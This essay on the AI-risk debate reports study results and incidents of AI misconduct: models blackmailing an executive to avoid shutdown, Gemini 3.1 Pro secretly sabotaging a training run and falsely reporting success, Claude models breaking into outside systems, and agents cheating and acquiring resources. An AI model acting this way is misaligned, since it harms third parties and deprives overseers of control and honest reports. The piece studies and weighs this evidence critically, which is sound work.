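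Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs in its training photographs, and we give it 100 new ones. There are 2^100 ways to label them, about 10^30, and only one is completely correct. Nearly all the others get about half the labels wrong. Someone who counted labellings would expect the network to do no better than guessing. Real networks do much better, because training doesn't pick at random from everything that fits the examples.

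The share of possible goals that are acceptable doesn't determine how likely training is to produce an acceptable one. Suppose an AI could have any of 1,000 goals, of which 10 are acceptable. If every goal is equally likely, the chance of an acceptable one is 1%. If training is 1,000 times as likely to produce each acceptable goal as each bad one, the chance is 91%. Yao's argument that safe systems are too thin a target to hit likewise doesn't establish how likely training is to produce one.

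Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, answered that Belrose and Pope should have counted the possible settings of a network's internal numbers. Far more settings produce simple patterns than complicated ones, so this count correctly predicts that networks will cope with new photographs. Someone who fears scheming can then reasonably ask whether a schemer is simpler, in this sense, than a model that does what people intend, but nobody knows how to do the count for a large model.

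Another answer is that the photographs show only that a network's *behaviour* carries over to new examples similar to the old ones. A schemer would also behave well on new tests that resembled its training, and would act differently only when it had a real opportunity. This is a fair reply to anyone who takes the success of neural networks as proof that scheming won't happen. But it doesn't make the raw count a good argument for scheming, because it gives no reason to think that training favours schemers.

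### Blackmail and sabotage in simulations

Experiments can show what trained models do. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in simulated offices. In one test, the model handled a company's email, and the messages showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. All the people were fictional, and Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use at that time.

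The 96% is the chance of blackmail in a situation the researchers built to provoke it. To estimate the risk in a real office, we would have to multiply it by the chance that such a situation arises, which nobody has measured. The model may also behave differently outside a test. In a version of the experiment where Claude Opus 4 considered whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded it was being tested.

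Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested newer models in a wider range of scenarios. In one, the model is a research agent at an AI company, and its team plans to use training to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent learns from old messages that it has already objected twice and that the project leader has restricted its right to post. In the main example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the file that controlled the change with one full of zeros. The training ran normally but removed nothing, and Gemini reported success. It admitted what it had done only when the leader asked directly whether anything was missing from its summary.

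Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models and used another model to classify the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, interfered in secret once. The other ten models never interfered in secret, although most of them sometimes blocked or altered the work openly.

Twenty runs leave a lot of uncertainty. By the formula Lynch and colleagues use, 11 secret interventions in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 34% to 74%, and zero in 20 is compatible with a rate as high as 16%. They also searched deliberately for failures and developed this scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that another model's low score may mean only that they hadn't found the version of the scenario that would make it fail. In 12 of its runs, Gemini wrote that it might be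 in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, so whether it mentioned a test explains little of the sabotage, though 20 runs are too few to be sure.

### Lessons from a chimpanzee

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, criticise research of this kind and compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. In the most famous story, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, as admirers thought, or she may have signed for the water and then for the bird. We can't tell which from the story alone, without a record of all the other signs she put together.

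Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in studies of AI scheming. Researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often leave out control conditions, and describe outputs in words that assume the model has human-like motives. A control changes one feature of a test and keeps the rest the same. In the sabotage scenario, for example, a researcher could give the agent the same powers and job, but an experiment it doesn't object to. If it secretly altered files just as often, the objection wouldn't explain the sabotage.

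Defenders reply that these demonstrations are meant to show that a failure can occur. One clear transcript refutes the claim that no current model would deceive its developers, without a rate or a control group. Lynch and colleagues add that a concrete case gives developers something to measure and guard against. They also ran a fixed scenario many times and published every transcript, which partly answers the complaint about anecdotes.

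This defence works only if the transcript shows the behaviour it is meant to prove possible. Playing a rebellious machine in an obvious piece of fiction is easier than deceiving a real employer, so a transcript of the first is not an existence proof of the second. According to the Jerusalem Post, Anthropic's explanation is that models learned the behaviour from stories in which AIs rebel when someone tries to switch them off. The company has since changed its training data, and Lynch and colleagues note that it reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

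If that explanation is right, the blackmail was imitation and gives little support to instrumental convergence, which predicts that agents will seek power to achieve their own goals. The victim suffers the same harm either way, but the cause matters for forecasts. Better training data might prevent imitation, while reasons that follow from having a goal should influence models more as they get better at planning.

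### Incidents outside the simulation

In 2026 the debate began to include incidents with real victims. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a separate case involving Claude Mythos 5, which the UK AI Security Institute reported later. In that case the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

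These cases come with denominators, and the rate depends almost entirely on which one we choose:

| What was counted | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins among all the transcripts that Anthropic searched | 4 in about 481 million | 1 in 120 million |
| Break-ins in Anthropic's first search, of tests where it thought Claude could have reached the internet | 3 in about 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 in the UK institute's test | 9 in 43 | 1 in 5 |

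The rows cover different models and different acts, so averaging them would be meaningless. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model had no opportunity to break into anything, so the first rate is a poor guide to what a model will do when it has one. The last rate is high because the model had a hacking task, internet access and none of the usual safeguards. That row is most relevant to a company about to give a model similar freedom, and is of little use to an ordinary chatbot user.

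People also disagree about what the break-ins show. According to a list of criticisms in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company told Congress that the faulty set-up caused them, not misaligned goals, and later retreated from this claim. A model that believes it is in a simulation may not intend to harm a stranger. But this model had evidence that its connection was live, and a careless agent with enough power could also do great damage.

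OpenAI also had incidents. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe groups of its agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. They campaign against building superhuman AI, which colours their account. If their account is broadly correct, though, there are now public examples of behaviour for which the 2023 review couldn't find any, and Carlsmith's fourth step looks more plausible than it did. The damage was far less than a trillion dollars, and the incidents provide much less evidence about his fifth step, in which people fail to regain control.

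### METR's review of Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a structured argument about the danger from the company's own models. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, notes that the company now rates the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

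Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of July was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

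The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. Even with better access, there would have been no agreed way to measure whether an AI would try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies publish scores on alignment tests, but that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Nobody can prove that an AI is safe either, because nobody can state mathematically what people intend.

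Because METR's agreement depends on the models' limited ability, it becomes less reassuring as models improve. If a model is safe because it couldn't carry out a takeover, a more capable model needs a new assessment, even if its goals are the same. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later with much more access to the company, again found the risk of catastrophe from the July models low. The review also found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. On METR's November figures, the length of task that the best models can complete grows about tenfold in a year, so a judgement based on what models could not do in July 2026 may not hold for their successors a year later.

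## When is a bare possibility reason enough to act?

There is no agreed way to measure the risk from next year's AI models, but companies will still have to decide whether to release them, and governments whether to allow it. People who face such a choice can't always wait for a probability. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) imagines a visitor to an arms factory who holds a newly finished pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody tells him to stop because it might be loaded. He should put it down, even though there is no reason at all to think it is loaded.

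The visitor doesn't need a probability to decide, because he could lose his life by continuing and gives up nothing worth having by stopping. Decisions about new technology are harder because stopping also means giving up benefits.

Hansson calls an argument a "mere possibility argument" if it draws a practical conclusion from the bare possibility of an outcome. He first analysed such arguments in the debate about nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. Opponents wanted to stop it because it could lead to mind control or to self-replicating machines that replace people. Enthusiasts wanted to continue because it could lead to devices that clear blocked arteries. Both sides used the same reasoning: A can lead to B, and B is terrible (or wonderful), so we should avoid (or do) A.

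There is no limit to how many of these arguments people can make. Almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war, and so could doing nothing. Anyone who acts only on the possibilities they have heard about will tend to follow whichever side campaigns hardest.

When something can cause harm, one way to decide whether to act is to ask how often it does. In one of Hansson's examples, a friend tells a smoker that cigarettes can kill, and the smoker replies that newspapers report the same about eggs and milk. The friend answers that about half of smokers die early because of smoking, while the dangers of eggs and milk are very uncertain.

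Hansson proposes two tests for cases where nobody has such figures. In the test of alternative effects, we ask whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. For example, brain implants that somebody could use to control people's behaviour might also let disabled people move again. In the test of alternative causes, we ask whether something equally important could just as plausibly happen without the action. For example, nanotechnology might widen the gap between rich and poor, but so might any other useful technology that received the money instead.

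If the two possibilities matter equally, they cancel, and neither is a reason to act. The tests no longer apply once someone has evidence that one possibility is more likely than the other. Hansson later made them the third step of a longer procedure:

1. Look for possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Use science to refute some of them or make them more specific.
3. Apply the two symmetry tests.
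4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are: whether the danger is new, whether it is unlimited in space or time, and whether it would disturb a complex system.
5. Imagine looking back on the decision later, and choose a course that would still be defensible.

The second step can give us reason to dismiss even a very serious possibility. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth, and the fear led to a lawsuit. Hansson explains in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* that a major reason for dismissing the fear was that particles with at least as much energy constantly strike the planet from space. There has been no comparable natural test of superintelligent AI.

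### Pause or hurry?

The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto, quoted by Fortune (2023), that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called the deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. He wrote "will", but nobody knew which cures AI would find, so his argument is the hopeful counterpart of the one that AI might kill everyone and people should therefore pause its development. We can put both through Hansson's tests:

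| | "AI might kill us, so pause" | "AI might cure disease, so hurry" |
|---|---|---|
| **Could the same action have the opposite effect?** | Building AI might save humanity, for example by stopping a pandemic | Hurrying might help somebody create a new disease |
| **Could the alternative have an equally important effect?** | During a pause, a less careful developer might build the dangerous system | Slower development, or research without AI, might find the same cures |

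As long as these are all bare possibilities, both arguments fail, and someone who has heard nothing else has no reason to prefer either policy.

Evidence can show which possibilities deserve more weight. Models have deceived people in simulations and broken into real computer systems during tests, which gives the fear of losing control some support that the fear of the collider never had. AI's proofs of famous conjectures give some support to the hope that it will speed up medical research, although a new drug also has to go through trials in patients. Whether a less careful developer would overtake the others during a pause depends on who joins the pause and how far behind the remaining developers are, and people can investigate both.

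Evidence can also leave a possibility with no support. Scientists can't be absolutely certain that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine never contributes to autism. But studies have found autism equally common in vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and nobody has suggested a plausible mechanism. Hansson points out that the vaccine protecting against autism is just as possible.

Pausing AI differs from hurrying in a way that doesn't depend on probabilities, because people can end a pause but can't undo an extinction. In July 1974 biologists put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Scientists at a conference in February 1975 agreed that the dangers were manageable, and the experiments resumed with safeguards. But Hansson also shows that precautions can outlast the reasons for them. In the early 1980s countries around the world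 imposed lifetime bans on blood donation by men who had sex with men, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Many still had the ban in 2020, although newer blood tests had made it unnecessary. A pause in AI could be equally hard to end, and any deaths caused by delayed cures would also be irreversible.

In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, Betz (2016) calls symmetry arguments "weak and preliminary" because fuller analysis makes them obsolete. Bostrom (2026) attempts such an analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since without superintelligence everyone now alive will die of age or disease.

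Even a small chance of success can favour launching a superintelligence quickly. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 with the medicine a superintelligence could invent. Even if a failed launch would kill everyone, launching raises their life expectancy unless the risk of failure is above about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 is about 40.

The result changes if people can wait. Suppose the risk today is 20%, and 1% of people die each year. Launching now gives an average of 1,120 years of life. Waiting a year gives about 1,180 if safety research during that year would cut the risk to 15%, but slightly less than launching now if it would cut the risk only to 19.5%. Under many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom finds it best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

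*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people who already exist, and it stresses that it leaves out other important factors. Someone would accept much less risk if they also cared about the generations that extinction would prevent. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Hansson's tests can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about values and numbers.

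### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Calculations like these use expected value. We multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. For example, a 10% chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $100, so by this method it is worth paying up to $100 to avoid the risk. The method works well for a company that insures thousands of houses, but it gives strange results when the probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous.

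In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a magical reward the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep his promise at 1 in 10^16. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 10^18 extra happy days, so the expected gain is 10^18/10^16 = 100 days, compared with the one day Pascal would give up. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

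If Pascal lowers the probability, the mugger can raise the offer. In Hiller and Hasan's *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023), Pascal tries a better defence, in which the chance of getting a reward shrinks as fast as the promised reward grows. The mugger then produces a boss with a vast number of accomplices who all make the same promise, and the expected value again has no limit. Hiller and Hasan's own solution is that there may be many muggers. For all Pascal knows, an equally mysterious stranger will reward him just as richly for keeping his wallet. If there are enough such chances of a reward for refusing, he can ignore the offer. This solution closely resembles the test of alternative causes.

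Pascal's mugging can arise even when the mugger claims no magical powers. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants a pint of beer and appeals to the minute chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's long-term future. If the future could hold 10^16 lives, even a 1 in 10^15 chance of saving them all has an expected value of ten lives.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, warn that similar reasoning strongly influences people who work on AI safety. On this reasoning, if extinction is immeasurably bad, preventing it outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. The warning is fair when an argument depends on astronomical stakes, but the case for acting on a 1% risk doesn't. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance that AI kills everyone means an expected loss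 of 80 million lives, not counting future generations. At the mugger's odds, the expected loss would be less than a millionth of one life.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that even a 1% risk of catastrophe would have drastic implications for policy. They suspect the true risk may be far lower, but that dispute is about evidence, and the puzzle about tiny probabilities doesn't help settle it.

Even if everyone agreed that the risk of extinction was 1%, they still wouldn't know which policy is best. Suppose a year's pause would delay cures and cause a million deaths. If it cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9%, it would save an expected 8 million lives. If it cut the risk only to 0.99%, it would save an expected 800,000, fewer than the deaths it caused. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that policymakers need to know how much an intervention would change the risk, and that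 it is unclear how they could work this out from a single "probability of doom."

### Belief and plausibility

A single probability also doesn't show how much the expert knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes that policymakers ask for two more numbers. "Belief" is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and "plausibility" is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

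Suppose we have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. We know of a star on one side out of six, so our belief that the die will land on a star is 1/6. Two sides have no star, so the plausibility of a star is 1 − 2/6 = 4/6. If we assume that the hidden sides are like the ones we have seen, the probability of a star is 1/3.

Lohn writes an expert's view of AI risk as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Then

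belief = C

plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

| [C, N, I] | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 1/6 | 1/3 | 4/6 |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.997 |

Two experts with the last two views would both report a 25% chance of catastrophe. The expert with no ignorance has all the relevant evidence and thinks the rest is chance, like the roll of a die whose faces are all known. The other has almost no evidence either way, and the 25% is the ratio of two tiny amounts of evidence. Further research could hardly change the first expert's estimate but could change the second's to almost anything, so a government that hears only "25%" can't tell whether more research is worth funding.

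People who assign very different probabilities to catastrophe could still agree about the evidence for it. Lohn takes estimates of 0.1% and 25% from two groups of forecasters in a study of AI risk. If each view is written as [belief in catastrophe, belief against it, uncertainty], then [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] would produce the first estimate and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] the second. Belief in catastrophe is 0.05% in both, so the groups would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they didn't know. Lohn thinks the reasons they actually gave point to different beliefs in catastrophe as well.

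Lohn admits that the new numbers are also attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that analysts have had less practice with them. Different rules for combining experts' views can also give very different answers. Suppose two independent experts put 15% and 20% on a claim being true, and the rest on its being false. Dempster's rule removes the cases where the experts contradict each other and scales up the rest, which makes belief and plausibility both 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance, which makes belief 3% and plausibility 32%.

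The formula for probability also fails when the evidence is one-sided. Lohn suggests that some worried experts may really mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], which is some evidence for catastrophe, none against it and a lot of ignorance. The formula turns this into a probability of 100%, because using it means assuming that everything unknown will turn out like the little that is known.

Someone who knows nothing about AI has to give a plausibility of 100% both to catastrophe and to the claim that AI will prevent one. Lohn expects that high plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policy, but these two figures express only bare possibilities, which cancel out as reasons to act.

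Anyone who has to act still needs something like a single number. If a bet on the die pays $6 if it lands on a star, the bet is worth $1 if valued by belief, $2 by probability and $4 by plausibility. Someone who can buy it for $3 has to decide which figure to use.

### Can governments use these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers base their estimates on similar past events, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can use physics to help calculate the risk from asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ by orders of magnitude.

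A forecaster can have a good record on other questions and still habitually exaggerate rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does too, except that they never go below 1%. Even if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scored better on a standard scoring rule. Someone who gives a 1% chance to an event whose true chance is one in a million could therefore have an excellent record. This is a strong reason not to trust an estimate of 1%, but it doesn't justify trusting an estimate of one in a million instead.

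They also make an argument about legitimacy. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and a forecaster's guess isn't one everybody should have to accept. They therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

Häggström (2017) had earlier objected to a similar demand from critics who dismissed arguments for superintelligence as showing only a "mere logical possibility". He replied that an opponent could just as arbitrarily presume that superintelligence is within reach until the critics showed what stood in the way. His reply is a good one when the question is what to believe, but Narayanan and Kapoor's demand is about what a state may force people to do. Someone can accept their demand without believing that the risk is low.

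AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that people who are very uncertain about a danger should not act as if they were certain there is none. Its main example is a 3 March 2020 article in which the economist Tyler Cowen described "growthers", who extrapolated the spread of the new coronavirus and expected a pandemic, and "base-raters", who thought the worst outcomes unlikely because the world rarely changes so fast. Governments that waited for proof lost time they could have used to prepare. AI Futures Project acknowledges that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing, so the pandemic doesn't show how often speculative fears come true.

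The forecasters add that estimates of the risk of nuclear war are disputed too. On Metaculus, a quarter of users put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Estimates for AI vary much more widely, and the forecasters concede that the AI case is harder, but they consider the difference one of degree.

A government that declines to estimate a risk still has to decide whether to act on it. Suppose a safety measure costs $100 billion and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion. By expected value, the measure is worth buying if the risk is above 0.2%. A government that rejects it for lack of a reliable estimate does what it would do if it were confident that the risk was below 0.2%. It may have other grounds for rejecting the measure, such as the argument from legitimacy, but then it has to defend those.

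Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to act. They favour policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to increase the risk. A commenter asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts of the risk are so unreliable, and whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. A rule that companies must report serious incidents would probably help whether the risk is negligible or high, because it would be easy to comply with and would supply some of the missing evidence. A long pause is harder to justify on those grounds. It would be a serious mistake if the risk is one in a million but could be well worthwhile if the risk is 10%, so people who argue for or against it rely on some view of how large the risk is, whether or not they give a number.

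## Why do the two sides so often answer different questions?

Public arguments about AI often leave out how large the danger is and how soon it could arrive. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, Liron Shapira maintains that "godlike intelligence" is coming soon, and points out that engineers already capture sunlight more efficiently than leaves do. His opponent, Igor, asks how soon, and says he doesn't expect it until 2032. Shapira replies that 2032 is soon by his definition. They disagree little about timing, but neither can tell until Igor names a date.

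### Five ways to change the question

Both sides change the question in the same ways. Many good examples come from interviews that The Hub, a Canadian news site, published with four scientists who were about to debate AI in Toronto in June 2023.

Sometimes one side says AGI won't come soon, and the other replies that it is possible. Debate moderator Rudyard Griffiths told Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, that some researchers thought AGI was decades away. Bengio granted that it might be, and asked, "can we take a chance?" That is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't dispute the date. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the same kind of answer about safety. He said nobody yet knew how to make human-level AI safe, but that expecting them to was like "asking for turbojets to be safe in 1930". Turbojets are evidence that engineers can make a dangerous machine safe, but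 not that they will do so for AI in time.

People also answer the claim that a disaster is possible by saying that it isn't inevitable. LeCun said that a disaster is "not going to happen by default", which doesn't contradict someone who says only that it could happen. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy likewise answers optimists with a claim that doesn't contradict theirs. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) reports that LeCun thinks the risks are manageable, while Yampolskiy thinks it is impossible to guarantee permanent safety. Airlines manage the risk of crashes but can't guarantee that there will never be another. But Yampolskiy adds that humanity gets no second chance after an extinction, and a risk of 0.1% a year comes to nearly 10% over a century. So they need to argue about the size of the yearly risk, which neither "manageable" nor "no guarantee" specifies.

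Each side tries to put the burden of proof on the other. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, rejected the idea that people might gradually hand all their decisions to machines: "I just don't see any evidence for that." A commenter on Byrnes's *Munk AI debate* (2023) argued that with 8 billion people alive, even a 0.0001% chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, so anyone who says that AI will be fine "has a much higher burden of proof". High stakes can make a small risk worth reducing, but they don't make it more likely. A lack of evidence counts against a danger only if we would expect to have seen evidence of it by now.

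People often go from saying "could" to saying "will" within a few sentences. Bengio told Griffiths that researchers might find the missing ingredients of human-level AI in a few years or might need decades. Later he said that the brain is a biological machine and that "It's almost sure we'll get there". He may be right, but the fact that the brain is a machine doesn't by itself show that we will. LeCun said he had a potential way to make AI safe, but nobody had built it, so "we don't know if it works". Moments later he concluded, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried."

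Finally, people change a definition after a success. De Toffoli and Duede did this when they called AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis an "empty triumph" because mathematicians didn't yet understand it. People who worry about AI can do the same when machines become safer in some respect. Bengio warned that an AI might do harm that it "doesn't realize" is bad for us. Mitchell argued in the debate that a superintelligent AI would not misinterpret our goals. A commenter on von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) thought her opponents should have answered that it would understand our goals and "just not care about them". Bostrom had already separated intelligence from goals in 2012, so that answer would not change his position. But as models get better at working out what people mean, someone who feared misunderstanding could switch to fearing indifference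 without admitting that the original worry had weakened.

### The Munk Debate

The motion debated in Toronto on 22 June 2023 was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it, and LeCun and Mitchell spoke against it. Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64% supported it and 36% opposed it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a win for the opponents.

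The win is doubtful. Von Wendt reports that the voting system broke down, so the organisers collected the final votes by email, and he didn't know how many people replied. If 500 people chosen at random had replied, the margin of error would have been about four percentage points, more than the three-point shift. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but that can't be worked out from the totals, which would also have moved by three points if 13% had turned against the motion and 10% had switched to supporting it.

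Griffiths defined an existential risk in roughly the usual way, but the speakers still took the motion to require different things:

| Speaker | What "poses an existential threat" required |
|---|---|
| Tegmark (for) | A chance above zero that AI wipes people out, whether through its own goals, a malicious user, or competition that leaves people powerless |
| Bengio (for) | Machines smarter than people that somebody could misuse or lose control of, whether they arrive in three years or thirty |
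| LeCun (against) | A danger that remains after engineers have worked on safety, and after people have refused to build what they can't make safe |
| Mitchell (against) | Evidence that AI could kill essentially everyone in the foreseeable future; disinformation, bias and economic disruption are not enough |

The motion contains no probability or date. According to *Munk Debate on AI*, Tegmark said on stage, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent," while LeCun called the risk "negligible". Both statements can be true, because LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping us out, which Tegmark put at 1 in 100 million, and that is still above zero. A motion such as "AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100" would have forced them to disagree, since von Wendt puts Tegmark's own estimate above 10%.

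Byrnes, who sides with Bengio and Tegmark, uses fire to explain another confusion. An outside observer can say that fire is no great threat to a modern city because firefighters and building codes stop it from spreading, but the fire chief has to treat it as a serious threat, or it would spread. LeCun was predicting how much danger would remain after the safety work, while Bengio was describing the danger that makes the work necessary. A week earlier, Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, had reported LeCun's view that an existential threat was "preposterously ridiculous". Yet LeCun told The Hub that making AI safe would be a "difficult, arduous engineering project". Bengio replied on stage that if LeCun was proposing solutions, there must be "a problem that needs to be fixed".

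Byrnes also complains that all four speakers drifted into arguing about how soon human-level AI would arrive and whether language models would lead to it. He notes that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, people would call it an existential threat today. LeCun bet in his interview that language models like ChatGPT would disappear within five years, which gives him until mid-2028. Even if he wins, that won't affect the motion, which covers all AI research.

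The speakers also shifted from the question of risk to policy. Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. That is a good reason to avoid the subject only if the risk of extinction is tiny, and whether it is tiny was the question under debate. Byrnes thinks the risk is very large, but he was weakly against the ban on large training runs that others had proposed that year.

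Von Wendt first listed 10% to 50% as Bengio's estimate of existential risk. Bengio corrected him in a comment, explaining that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

### How fast is "normal"?

Writers have more room to define their terms than speakers on a stage, but they can also end up answering different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society without being anything like a separate species. Narayanan's slides for the paper divide this kind of transformation into invention, which produces methods such as language models; innovation, which turns them into products such as code editors; and diffusion, in which people adopt the products and adapt to them.

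AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which attributes six theses to Narayanan and Kapoor and argues against each. The theses include that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict "speed limits", and that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible".

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow diffusion comes largely from software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of the about 50 uses they found relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a hospital prediction tool that missed two thirds of cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. AI Futures Project answers that the speed of diffusion depends on the most aggressive users, not the most cautious ones. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used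 ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it.

This is a good reply to the claim that safety worries will keep AI out of important work for decades, but it is less effective against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about the size of AI's effect. They point out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. A technology can quickly reach most of a profession and still do little of the profession's work. AI Futures Project objects that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

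The charge about speed limits applies to only part of what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. They claim "extremely strong safety-related speed limits" only for highly consequential tasks. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor are much less definite about research on AI methods. They allow that AI might improve itself without limit, and say that their argument about impacts would hold even then.

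AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so an AI that learned as efficiently from experience wouldn't need decades. This is a fair point about cars, but Narayanan and Kapoor also mention experiments on people, such as drug trials. A trial that measures five-year survival takes five years, however quickly an AI learns from the results.

Calling AI progress "gradual" also leaves open how fast it will be, which is what the two sides disagree about. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment when it begins to improve itself. AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment, because exponential growth is continuous too. It adds that a continuous curve can still be very steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

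The underlying disagreement is about whether slow diffusion matters. AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, inside companies that adopt their own models immediately. The resulting superintelligence could remove obstacles elsewhere, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. If that is right, the habits of hospitals in 2025 are a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. But in its reply, the group mostly takes this forecast from its other work, which it calls its strongest response, so the reply gives someone who doubts the forecast little new reason to accept it.

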